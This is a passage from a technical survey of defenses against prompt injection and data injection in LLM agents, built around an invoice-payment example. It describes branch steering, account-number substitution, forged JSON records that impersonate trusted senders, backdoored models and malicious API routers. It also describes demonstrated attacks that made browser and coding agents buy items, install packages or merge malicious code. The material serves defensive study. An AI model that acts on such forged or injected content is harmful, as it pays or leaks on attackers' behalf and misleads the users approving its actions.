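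*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the attack on IsolateGPT, which runs each app in isolation but has a central planner. The user asked for a taxi fare and had two apps that could supply one, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out. The planner followed it, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare, with no sign that the agent had dropped MetroHail. The paper adds that f-Secure, an earlier information-flow design, also trusts descriptions.

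Their own system, ACE, keeps the descriptions of installed tools away from the planner. The planner reads only the user's request, invents the tools it would need and writes a program that uses them. For the invoice, it might invent a mail search, a payment tool and a mail sender, each with a short description and a list of inputs and outputs. A separate component then looks for matching installed tools. It first discards those whose descriptions differ too much in meaning from the invented ones. A language model then judges each remaining pair of invented and installed tools separately, so that one tool's description cannot cause another tool to be rejected. ACE checks the finished program against information-flow rules before running it. A hostile tool's description can still get it matched to an invented tool, but it cannot add steps to the program.

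An operator can also change a tool after the user has approved it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists this as a "rug pull". Pinning the approved description prevents this, but does not protect against a description that was hostile from the start.

### Earlier turns and retries

Assistants usually keep some memory between requests, and that memory can carry attacker text to the planner. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an Acme invoice and keep its details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the software puts Monday's email into Tuesday's prompt, an instruction in the email can change the new plan. *SPA* calls this a delayed planning attack. If the planner does not see the email, its program may still retrieve the stored account number and pass it to `pay`, which is a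 delayed execution attack. Dongol's proofs exclude the first case by assuming that a fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content.

SPA calls its planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, call the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The language allows no arithmetic or free-form code in a step's arguments, so software can read the plan and trace which values each step depends on. The software does this before anything runs, and rejects the whole plan if an untrusted value, or a condition based on one, would affect a tool that requires trusted input. CaMeL, by contrast, checks each call only when the program reaches it.

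When the plan finishes, SPA stores each result's value, its label and a short record for later planners. The record gives the value's type, the planner's notes on its purpose and meaning, and the request that produced it. On Tuesday the planner can see that it has an Acme invoice with an amount and an account number, but it can't see either value. It writes a step that retrieves the invoice, and the account number comes back with Monday's untrusted label. If the policy for `pay` requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan.

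To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five turns, in which later turns need results from earlier ones. They used GPT-5.4 nano as both planner and quarantined model. The table gives percentages, with task completion measured in runs without an attack.

| What the planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed, single request | Attacks succeeding, single request | Tasks completed, several turns | Attacks succeeding, several turns |
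|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tools and stored values | off | not tested | not tested | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Installed tools and records of stored values | off | 53.0 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Installed tools and records of stored values | on | 29.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 0.2 |
| Invented tools and records of stored values | off | 14.1 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented tools and records of stored values | on | 6.7 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

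Hiding stored values from the planner did little to hinder its reuse of earlier results. Without label checks, it retrieved a suitable result in 95.4% of the turns where one was available. But the test gives little evidence that hiding the values improves security, so the argument for hiding them rests on the design. Showing them to the planner raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%. The researchers say that the attack was a weak test of this route, since most of the planted instructions never became part of a later plan. They also ran no ordinary agent for comparison, so the low rates may partly reflect how well GPT-5.4 nano resists this attack.

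The label checks reduced utility much more. They stopped about 53% of the single-request runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input, as the invoice job does. Hiding tool descriptions reduced utility even more. SPA borrowed ACE's method of planning with invented tools, and in about three quarters of those runs it could not match the invented tools to installed ones. Li and colleagues report high utility for ACE in their own tests, so SPA's model or its matching threshold may explain part of the loss.

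Retries are another way for outside text to reach the planner. CaMeL gives its planner up to ten rounds to repair a program that fails. If the quarantined model returns a sentence where the program expects a number, Python's usual error message quotes the sentence. Unless the interpreter removes the quoted text, the attacker's words appear in the planner's prompt. SPA avoids this by never retrying. If a plan fails at any stage, the request fails and the planner receives no feedback.

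*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests a defense in which the planner commits to every call that changes something before the agent reads any data. Fixed code then requires each call's target to appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded with both rules in place, but 53 of 7,432 did when the researchers let the planner add calls after reading data. The check on targets was still running, so these attacks used only targets that the user had mentioned. For example, an attack could make an agent that had already paid Acme pay it again.

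### Weak models that write their own rules

Xu and colleagues also tested how well small models do the planner's job. They used four defenses in which the agent's own model writes what they call a security artifact, which software then enforces. They ran these defenses on 15 open-weight models, 13 with between 1.7 billion and 12 billion parameters and two with 32 billion and 35 billion. They tested each model against 929 attacks from AgentDojo.

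| Defense | What the model writes | Models with a successful attack (of 15) | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 15 | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Progent | a policy on which calls the agent may make | 14 | 676 | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | a graph of the planned tool calls | 13 | 435 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | the expected calls and a checklist of parameters | 11 | 214 | 35.7% |
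| CaMeL | a program | 3 | 20 | 24.9% |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT each rely on what a model writes, and a mistake in it can permit an attack. Progent's policies erred in both directions, letting 676 attacks through and blocking 25% to 77% of the state-changing calls that agents attempted under attack. Its model also updates the policy after each successful call, so text it had read by then may have caused some of these failures. DRIFT's results look better than they are because, on the four models where no attack succeeded against it, the agent completed fewer than 10% of the tasks and so did little that an attacker could redirect.

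CaMeL's model writes the program but not the policies, which Xu and colleagues took from CaMeL's designers. The main effect of a bad program is therefore that the user's task fails. On eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a runnable program. On Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code. The repair rounds also increased CaMeL's token use, which was about 94,000 per run, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent.

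A program that runs can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues examined the 1,046 of 1,455 tasks that their own defense failed with no attacker present. In 448 of these failures, the planner chose the wrong state-changing calls or left some out, and in 354 of those 448 it chose no state-changing calls at all. In the invoice job, such a planner might pay Acme but skip the step for the accountant, or skip both.

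The paper concludes that larger models in this range do not write better artifacts. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. But the largest model was also much easier to hijack without a defense. By the paper's counts, Progent stopped a little over half of the attacks that succeeded without a defense on each model, so its policies did not get worse with size. The larger model was better at carrying out attackers' instructions, and the policies did not make up for that. Progent did far better with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model, cutting successful attacks from 211 to 22.

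Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between capability and the rate of bad artifacts. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. Larger models in the Gemma 4 family did write better programs for CaMeL, with the share of runs without a working program falling from 22.9% to 3.3%.

The study therefore gives good reason not to let a small local model write its own security policy. It does not show how frontier models would perform, because the researchers tested none. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning and ran each configuration once on one benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lost far fewer tasks under CaMeL than GPT-4.1 did, which suggests that stronger planners cope better.

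Models that write better programs are not necessarily better at resisting bad input, however. *PlanFlip* (2026), which attacks multi-agent systems by planting text in the planner's context, reports that more capable models were more vulnerable during planning. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the planner was also biased toward approving the corrupted plan, and only a reference planner built on a different model broke that pattern.

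### Backdoored models and untrusted providers

A capable planner offers no protection if someone has altered it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) warns that an untrusted training provider or dataset can put a backdoor into a model, a hidden behavior that appears when the model meets some trigger. This warning is about models in general and is not a finding about planners. In CaMeL, a trigger in the invoice email would not reach the planner, so an attacker would have to put it in the user's request, a tool description or something else the planner reads.

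A reply from an uncompromised model can also be altered on its way back to the agent. Many developers reach models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router can read the whole exchange, and the agent cannot tell whether a reply came from the provider or was substituted. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in use that can alter tool calls or steal secrets.

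In CaMeL, a router could insert the attacker's account number into the planner's program, with the same result as the pasted payment note. The `send_email` rule would still limit who could receive the user's mail, but it wouldn't stop the router from reading that mail on its way to the quarantined model.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign their responses so that the agent can detect changes. A signature would expose the inserted account number but would not stop the router from reading the mail.

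## Steering a fixed plan through its branches

A planner can write a sensible program from an honest request, with no outside text in its prompt, and an attacker can still influence which steps run. The invoice program contains an `if` that tests a value from an email, so whoever writes the email helps decide which branch the program takes. In branch steering, which Foerster and colleagues named, the attacker supplies false data to send a fixed plan down the branch he prefers. He adds no step to the plan, so control-flow integrity still holds, as Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm for their own definition.

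### One false answer in the invoice job

The user set the £500 limit so that she would see large bills before paying them. If she has also saved Acme's account as a payee, `pay` accepts it without approval. Acme could then bill £499 for work it never did, or split a disputed £1,500 bill into four, and the agent would pay without asking her.

The program does limit the damage, because it pays the same amount that it tested, so no single run can pay £500 or more. But that protection depends on how the planner wrote the program. In the FIDES version, one call to the quarantined model returns true or false for whether the amount is under £500, and a separate call extracts the amount. Acme could send a bill for £5,000 with a hidden instruction to answer "true" to any question about a limit. The two answers would then contradict each other, but nothing compares them. Under the looser policy, which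 tolerates one untrusted bit and checks only the account, the agent pays £5,000 without asking. A CaMeL planner could make the same mistake by asking the two questions separately.

How much the attacker gains depends on what the condition is about. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. A hostile file can get itself marked as an invoice, but its author could have done that with a real invoice. The £499 bill is similar, since Acme could have sent an honest one for that amount.

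Steering is more useful to an attacker when their text decides a question about someone else's data. The invoice program gives the quarantined model all the mailbox search results in one call, so a stranger's email can change how the model reports Acme's genuine bill. Reading each email in a separate call, as in the folder example, would prevent that.

### Counting the paths

Each yes-or-no condition that untrusted data decides gives the attacker at most one bit of choice, so *k* such conditions in a row let him choose among up to 2^*k* paths. If each condition is instead inside one branch of the condition before it, there are only *k* + 1 paths. Loops increase the number, because a condition inside a loop can test new data on every pass. If the user asks the agent to pay every Acme invoice under £500 and the search returns ten emails, the program has one `if` but up to 2^10 = 1,024 paths.

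The planner wrote every path, so the attacker can do no more harm than the worst one allows. With ten emails, that is ten payments of up to £499.99. A policy that capped the day's total would limit the loss whatever the emails contained. A plan that only reads and sorts mail may have no harmful path, even if it has twenty conditions and over a million paths.

This bound is looser for FIDES, because its planner chooses each action after it receives earlier answers. It could reconstruct a hidden value through repeated yes-or-no queries. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to agents that operate a screen, they limited each run to 70 function calls and each variable to five uses.

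They also measured how much real plans branch. They generated three plans for each task in AgentDojo and in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which gave 242 plans for AgentDojo and 886 for OSWorld. They then parsed each plan and traced where the values in its conditions came from. For the desktop tasks, they used both a generic prompt and their own planning method, NOVA, which has the planner write a check before each action.

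| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop tasks, generic prompt | Desktop tasks, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on the quarantined model | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Conditions decided by values inside the plan | 79.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

An attacker can't influence values inside the plan, such as loop counters and flags that the planner set itself. These values decide 79.4% of the conditions on AgentDojo, which would leave fewer than one branch per plan open to outside data. The row above gives 1.9 branches, about half of the total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way there are few paths, since two open conditions allow at most four. The NOVA plans have 24 open conditions, which allow up to about 17 million paths. The real number is much lower because many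 of the branches are fallbacks that lead to the same result, but nobody could review such a plan path by path.

AgentDojo's tasks are also simple, and few contain a condition like the £500 limit. An office assistant with standing instructions about who may be paid, how much and when would have more branches that outside data could influence than these averages suggest.

### Checking the worst path before the run

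Foerster and colleagues rank an attacker's goals by what the plan must already contain. Sending a screen-operating agent to a malicious site takes one false answer about something the plan already looks for, such as a cookie notice. Moving money requires a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent that is logged in, and at least two consistent false answers, for example about the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something. The attacker cannot add a step that the plan lacks.

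Plans for the invoice job rank high on this list because they include reading mail, sending mail and paying. An attacker also needs less deception against an agent that calls tools than against one that clicks buttons. If Acme's account is already saved, one false amount is enough to start a payment.

A defender can search for the worst path before the agent runs. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, does this with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach.

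1. CaMeLoT converts the planner's code into a finite-state machine, with states for the tool calls, branches and loops. It treats a loop as a free choice between another pass and leaving.
2. It marks which variables and arguments come from trusted sources. Output from the quarantined model ranks as the least trusted.
3. The model checker tests the machine against policies written as logical formulas.
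4. If a formula fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planner tries to repair the program.

One of the paper's policies is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The checker follows both sides of each `if` without knowing what the email will contain, so an attacker gains nothing by controlling the condition. On the invoice program it would find the payment branch, whose amount comes from the quarantined model, and reject the program before the software opened the mailbox. The planner could then add a question to the user before the payment, if the operator's policy accepts payments approved in that way. It can safely read the checker's feedback, because no tool has run yet and the feedback contains no outside text.

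The checker does not have the actual values, so CaMeL still has to enforce anything that depends on them, such as the £500 limit, during the run. Nikolaou and colleagues describe taint as passing from a value to values derived from it. A program that paid a fixed £400 retainer to a saved account whenever an email reported that the work was finished would therefore seem to satisfy the formula above, even though the payment depends on the email. A formula that required the user's approval before every payment would catch it. The checker also rejects some safe plans because of how it treats loops.

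### STEER-Bench

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, the first benchmark for this kind of attack, and a defense called COBRA. Both are for computer-use agents, which read the screen, operate the mouse and keyboard, and may also call tools over MCP. The benchmark has 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Some tasks face several versions of an attack, which makes 199 attack cases, divided into nine suites.

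The researchers ran each case against the complete COBRA system and against a version with one protection switched off. They also ran 74 of the cases against two agents without COBRA: an ordinary agent and the two-model agent that Foerster and colleagues had built earlier. They couldn't run the other cases against these two agents, because those cases involve MCP tools or approved descriptions that the agents don't use. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, which was zero against complete COBRA.

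| Suite | What the attack tries | Cases | COBRA, one protection off | Two-model agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRE | change a value in a permitted web request | 26 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DEST | send a permitted action to another site or endpoint | 24 | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| MCP | call a forbidden tool, or use forbidden arguments | 15 | 67 | not run | not run |
| Cross-channel | move an operation between web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
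| PROV | supply a critical value from an untrusted source | 33 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| TRUST | change a site or tool description after approval | 5 | 80 | not run | not run |
| CFI | add an action that is not in the plan | 9 | 67 | 89 | 89 |
| STEP | use a permission after its branch has ended | 10 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| ULTRA | break constraints inside four nested branches | 5 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Overall, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the ordinary agent and 89.5% against the two-model agent, a difference of about four attacks in 74 cases. Separating the models barely lowered the success rate, as one would expect when most of the attacks need no new instruction.

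The two-model agent ran without label policies, so its score is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform with a strict rule on payments. The ordinary agent ran on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, and a stronger model might notice more of the false data.

The attacks in the CFI row try to add an action outside the plan. Two-model designs are supposed to make this impossible, yet 89% of the attacks succeeded against the two-model agent. The paper doesn't explain why, but the scoring may be responsible. An attack counts as successful when a harmful web request or tool call goes out, and a planned click in the wrong place on a screen can cause a request that isn't in the plan.

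### How COBRA works

COBRA limits in advance what the agent may do in each branch, but it does not try to stop untrusted data from reaching a condition.

1. **Approval.** The user approves descriptions of the tools and, where they exist, of the websites that the agent will use. A website's description, called a sitemap, lists its operations, such as "post a comment", with the address and data fields of each. COBRA stores a SHA-256 hash of every approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If a description changes, COBRA stops relying on it until the user approves the new version.
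2. **Planning.** The planner writes a branching program from the request and the approved descriptions. If the job needs a security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorized source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the run starts.
3. **Annotation.** Ordinary code parses the program and lists its branches. The planner then annotates each branch with the sites, tools and values that it permits. Nothing has yet read any data from the current run.
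4. **Reading.** During the run, the quarantined model reads the screen and must return a value of the declared type, such as a number, or report that it can't see one. Ordinary code evaluates the condition.
5. **Resolution.** A component called the Branch Resolution Hub fills the values into the chosen branch's constraints and combines these with the constraints of any enclosing branches. A missing value or a wrong type fails the check.
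6. **Refresh.** When the program leaves a branch, the hub restores the earlier constraints, so permissions from that branch expire.
7. **Enforcement.** Two proxies inspect outgoing web requests and MCP calls and block any that break the current constraints. The MCP proxy also checks that a call goes to the approved server, which prevents another server from offering a tool with the same name.

The checks apply to requests rather than clicks, because the same click can open a tab or confirm a transfer, depending on what is under the pointer.

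For the invoice job, with mail and payments available as MCP tools, the annotations might be:

```
whole task:     search_email; send_email to the accountant only
amount < 500:   pay, with account = saved Acme account,
                amount = invoice.amount, and amount < 500
otherwise:      no payment
```

The £5,000 attack now fails because the proxy compares the amount in the payment call with the limit. A second payment while the agent is writing the summary also fails, because the permission to pay expired when its branch ended.

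The £499 bill still goes through, because Zingrillo and colleagues state that an attacker's value can select a branch if it satisfies every constraint, as this one does. This falls short of data-flow integrity, because the email still decides which branch runs. The planner could get closer to it by accepting the amount only from messages that verifiably came from Acme, but this wouldn't stop an attack by Acme itself. COBRA could instead ask the user for the amount before the run, but she gave the agent the job so that she wouldn't have to look it up.

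### Testing the 0% result

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks and retained 97% of the two-model agent's performance when no attack was present. It blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 attack-free cases, three of them in the suite that tests permission expiry.

The tests with protections switched off show that each part of COBRA stops attacks that the other parts let through. But the same researchers designed both the defense and the benchmark. They built each suite around one of COBRA's protections, so the benchmark contains few attacks that COBRA was not designed to stop.

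The scoring favors COBRA as well. An attack counts as successful only if its harmful action violates the constraints in force at that moment, so the £499 bill doesn't count. A £4,999 payment wouldn't count either if the planner had carelessly written "amount < 5000". The 0% result shows that COBRA enforces the constraints the planner wrote, but not how often the planner writes good ones.

The attacker in these tests knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. For a widely used assistant, it seems safer to assume, as Foerster and colleagues did earlier, that the attacker can roughly predict the plan. Three AgentDojo plans for the same task had an average overlap of 0.39, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of possible paths. The overlap was only 0.04 for NOVA's desktop plans, although they share routines such as closing cookie notices. An attacker who had studied the likely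 constraints could look for the most damaging value that satisfied them, but Zingrillo and colleagues did not test this.

They also ran COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other researchers, and report that it blocked all 1,259 that fell within its threat model.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Within the threat model | Why the others fell outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | they use channels such as outgoing mail, which the web proxy doesn't inspect |
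| WASP | 21 | 19 | the harm is in the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | the tool call is identical, and the server does something different with it |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | they target the software around the agent, such as the network transport |

Of the 53 attacks outside the threat model, COBRA still stopped the 30 from OS-Harm, because they tried to add actions to the plan. COBRA claims no protection against the other 23. The 1,259 attacks are also a narrow sample, since 96% of them come from MCPTox and consist of hostile instructions in tool descriptions. They test the tool checks well but add little evidence about branch steering.

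COBRA's 97% compares it with another two-model agent, which completes fewer tasks than the best ordinary agents. On OSWorld-MCP, a set of 361 desktop tasks with tools, COBRA completed 36.8% using GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS to read the screen, with up to five attempts per task. UI-TARS alone completed 23.5%, so the stronger planner helped. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8%, while Sonnet 5 as an ordinary agent completed 51.0%. With Kimi K2.5, the rate fell from 42.1% as an ordinary agent to 25.5% in COBRA. A planner that can't see the screen must anticipate everything that might appear there, which hurts capable models more than small ones.

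Generating five plans and merging them into one program recovered some of the loss. With UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. Merging also adds alternative routes to the program, which gives an attacker more branches to choose from, each with its own constraints.

COBRA's protection also depends on the website descriptions, or sitemaps. Without one, the web proxy can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there. In the WASP tests, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without sitemaps, and none succeeded with them. In one test, the user wanted to comment on an issue in GitLab, a code-hosting site, and the attack tried to add a deploy key, which grants access to a code repository.

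Few websites publish such descriptions. The researchers built a crawler, MESA, to draft them. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks in OSWorld-MCP and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks from another benchmark. They intend the site's owner to correct and publish each draft, and each user to approve it before COBRA relies on it. An operation or field that the description omits can't have a constraint of its own. If a payment page submits only an invoice number, the proxy has no amount to compare with the £500 limit.

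## Substituting values inside permitted actions

Branch steering can make the agent pay a bill that the user would have questioned, but the money still goes to Acme. To get the money himself, a thief has to change the account number, which he can do without planting an instruction. He sends the user an ordinary-looking Acme invoice that gives his own account number. The planner's search finds the invoice, the quarantined model correctly copies out the number, and the agent makes the payment the user asked for, but sends it to the thief's account.

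This is value substitution. The email contains no instructions for the model, so a filter that looks for injected instructions finds nothing. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help either, because, as *SPA* points out with a similar invoice, a fixed plan can still pass the attacker's account number to the payment tool.

### Data injection

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call attacks of this kind data injection. They compare them to data-only attacks on ordinary software, which change a program's behavior through its data and leave its code alone. They describe two forms:

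- In an unsafe data flow, outside data fills a tool's argument or the agent's final answer. For example, a user asks for a news summary by email, and a phishing link from a hostile article ends up in the message. The false account number is another case.
- In an unsafe control flow, the agent treats outside data as instructions because the user's request requires it. For example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the guide comes from a fake repository.

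Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) gives the planner names in place of untrusted data, much as FIDES does, and passes the raw data to a second agent with few permissions. Before the planner uses a named value in a call that the second agent couldn't make by itself, PFI pauses and shows the user the raw value, its source and the argument it would fill.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on 19 file-system tasks and on AgentDojo, where they changed some tasks to draw on sources that an attacker could write to, such as user reviews instead of ratings. Against ordinary agents, data injection succeeded on 34% to 53% of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and on 79% to 89% of the file-system tasks. A model that usually resisted prompt injection could still be vulnerable to data injection. On AgentDojo, prompt injection succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12% of tasks, and data injection on 38%.

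The success criterion was easy to meet, because an attack counted whenever the attacker's data went directly into a privileged action. Many of the tasks require the agent to put outside data directly into such an action.

No attack succeeded against PFI, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked once PFI alerted the user, regardless of the user's response. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. The researchers acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to judge an alert, or may approve it for convenience. PFI also lets users always trust a source, so one hasty answer can turn off later alerts about it.

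The PFI evaluation also included f-secure, an earlier design that hides untrusted data from the planner but doesn't check where the data goes. It stops prompt injection but not data injection. The ordinary agent completed 12% of AgentDojo tasks without falling to an attack, compared with 40% for f-secure and 62% for PFI. Data injection explains only part of the gap between f-secure and PFI, because f-secure also never lets outside data influence the plan, even when the user wants it to.

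### Forged fields in a record

A careful planner might take the account number only from a message that Acme sent. Whether this works depends on what checks the sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) shows that a model can easily misidentify the sender.

A tool usually returns an email as a record with named fields. The mail service fills in the message ID and sender, which the researchers class as trusted. Whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body, which are untrusted. Only punctuation marks called delimiters separate the trusted fields from the untrusted ones. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, these include quotation marks and braces.

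The attacker writes an email body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. The fake record lists Acme's billing address as the sender and contains the attacker's account number. A parser, which follows the format's exact rules, reads this as one email with a strange body. The quarantined model may read it as two emails, the second from Acme, and return the attacker's account number when the program requests the one in Acme's message.

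Choi and colleagues define this attack by contrasting it with instruction injection. They write *I* for the instructions in the model's input, D_T for the trusted data, D_U for the untrusted data and D_A for the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that one text is embedded in another, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output.

```
instruction injection:  LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A))  ≈  LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))
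agent data injection:   LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A))  ≈  LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))
```

The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the attacker can write only to an untrusted field. The model behaves as if the attacker's text came from the user or developer under instruction injection, and from the mail service under agent data injection. Most defenses against prompt injection keep the attacker's text out of *I*, which does not prevent agent data injection.

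### Why escaping doesn't work

SQL injection needs the exact character that the database's parser treats as a delimiter. Programs can therefore defend against it by escaping such characters in the input, which marks them as ordinary text. JSON tools likewise escape quotation marks by putting a backslash before each one.

A parser always follows that rule, but a model interprets text by its most probable meaning, so it may treat a rough imitation of a record as a real one. Choi and colleagues call the use of such imitations probabilistic delimiter injection. They tried several delimiters in JSON on GPT-5.2, and the choice made little difference. Attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs.

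The structure of the forged text mattered more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while stray fake fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. This suggests that the models respond to a record's overall pattern rather than to particular characters, although the researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

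The attacker has to know the format the agent uses. He can often read it in open-source code or see it by running his own copy of the agent. When a company builds the records on its own servers, he has to trick the model into revealing the format, which doesn't always work.

### Results on six models

The main test used 157 cases and six models from the second half of 2025: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Of these cases, 112 used JSON records of emails, calendar events, cloud files, GitHub issues and comments, and paper reviews. The other 45 used the simplified list of page elements that a browser agent reads. The model had to answer a question such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

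Choi and colleagues also tested two defenses. Randomization adds an unpredictable code to each field name, or uses one in place of each page element's number, so the attacker doesn't know what to imitate. Sanitization strips characters that look like delimiters from untrusted fields. The table gives the range across the six models in percent.

| Defense | Attacks succeeding, JSON | Attacks succeeding, web pages | Correct answers without an attack, JSON | Correct answers without an attack, web pages |
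|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3 | 33.3–100.0 | 81.2–84.8 | 97.8–100.0 |
| Randomization, attacker doesn't guess the code | 0.0–3.0 | 0.0 | 74.1–83.9 | 97.8–100.0 |
| Randomization, attacker guesses correctly | 0.0–3.0 | 60.0–100.0 | 74.1–83.9 | 97.8–100.0 |
| Sanitization | 0.0–3.0 | 0.0–26.7 | 67.9–72.3 | 67.2–80.6 |

Web pages were easier to attack because browser agents don't escape the delimiters in page text, which lets an attacker insert real ones. Every attack on web pages succeeded against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and a third of them succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

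### Attacks on real products and misled approvals

Choi and colleagues also attacked commercial agents. They demonstrated that the attacks work but did not measure how often.

- **Browser agents.** A product review contained text that looked like a "Read More" button and reused the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The user asked for a summary of the reviews, and the agent clicked to buy. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers.
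- **Coding agents.** A comment on GitHub contained a forged second comment, apparently from one of the project's maintainers, that recommended a package. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, and the agent installed the package. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code and found a harmless edit. The agent merged the real, malicious change without reading it. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.
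- **Email assistants.** ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to a mailbox, named a forged sender as the author of a message. This is the version that matters most for the invoice job.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

Several of these agents asked the user for approval first, but this did not help. Claude Code described the package as suggested by the maintainer, because the model writing the description had already misread the comment. Its request to merge the code change gave only the change's number. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on a website but did not name the button. A developer could have caught the malicious change by reading the code herself, but she had asked the agent to do that for her.

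How well an approval request protects the user therefore depends on what writes it. Suppose the invoice agent asks, "Pay £320 to the account in Acme's email?" If a model wrote that sentence after misreading the email, the request repeats the attacker's lie. Software that wrote the request from its own records could instead show the account number and the sender address that the mail service recorded. PFI's alerts work roughly this way. The user still needs Acme's real account number to compare with the one shown.

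### Results against agent defenses

Choi and colleagues then tested nine agent configurations, all using GPT-5.2, on 96 AgentDojo tasks. They wrote 108 data injections, which forge records, and also ran 935 of the benchmark's ordinary instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time against every configuration, including the undefended agent. The table shows how often the data injections succeeded.

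| Configuration | How it works | Data injection succeeding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | no added defense | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | a classifier screens incoming text | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | a second model reviews the agent's actions | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | a planner delegates to isolated agents | 40.7 |
| Randomization | field names carry unpredictable codes | 28.7 |
| CaMeL, no policies | separated models only | 25.0 |
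| CaMeL, normal | separated models, labels and policies | 23.1 |
| Progent | a model-written policy limits tool calls | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | labels also pass from conditions to the steps they control | 0.0 |

The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably smaller than in these results. The researchers wrote the data injections for this study, knowing the format, while the instruction injections came from a benchmark published in 2024. Attackers who tune their instructions to the target succeed much more often than 0.7% of the time. Still, the undefended GPT-5.2 agent followed almost none of the standard instructions but acted on about half of the forged records, so training models to ignore injected instructions evidently doesn't teach them to check where data came from.

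The screening tools did badly because the attacks contained nothing they were designed to detect. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 because the agent was still doing the user's task. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer would have had little chance of finding the forged record.

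Without policies, CaMeL reduced the number of successful attacks from 53 to 27. Choi and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL storing untrusted data in variables. But the quarantined model still reads the forged record and can return the wrong account number.

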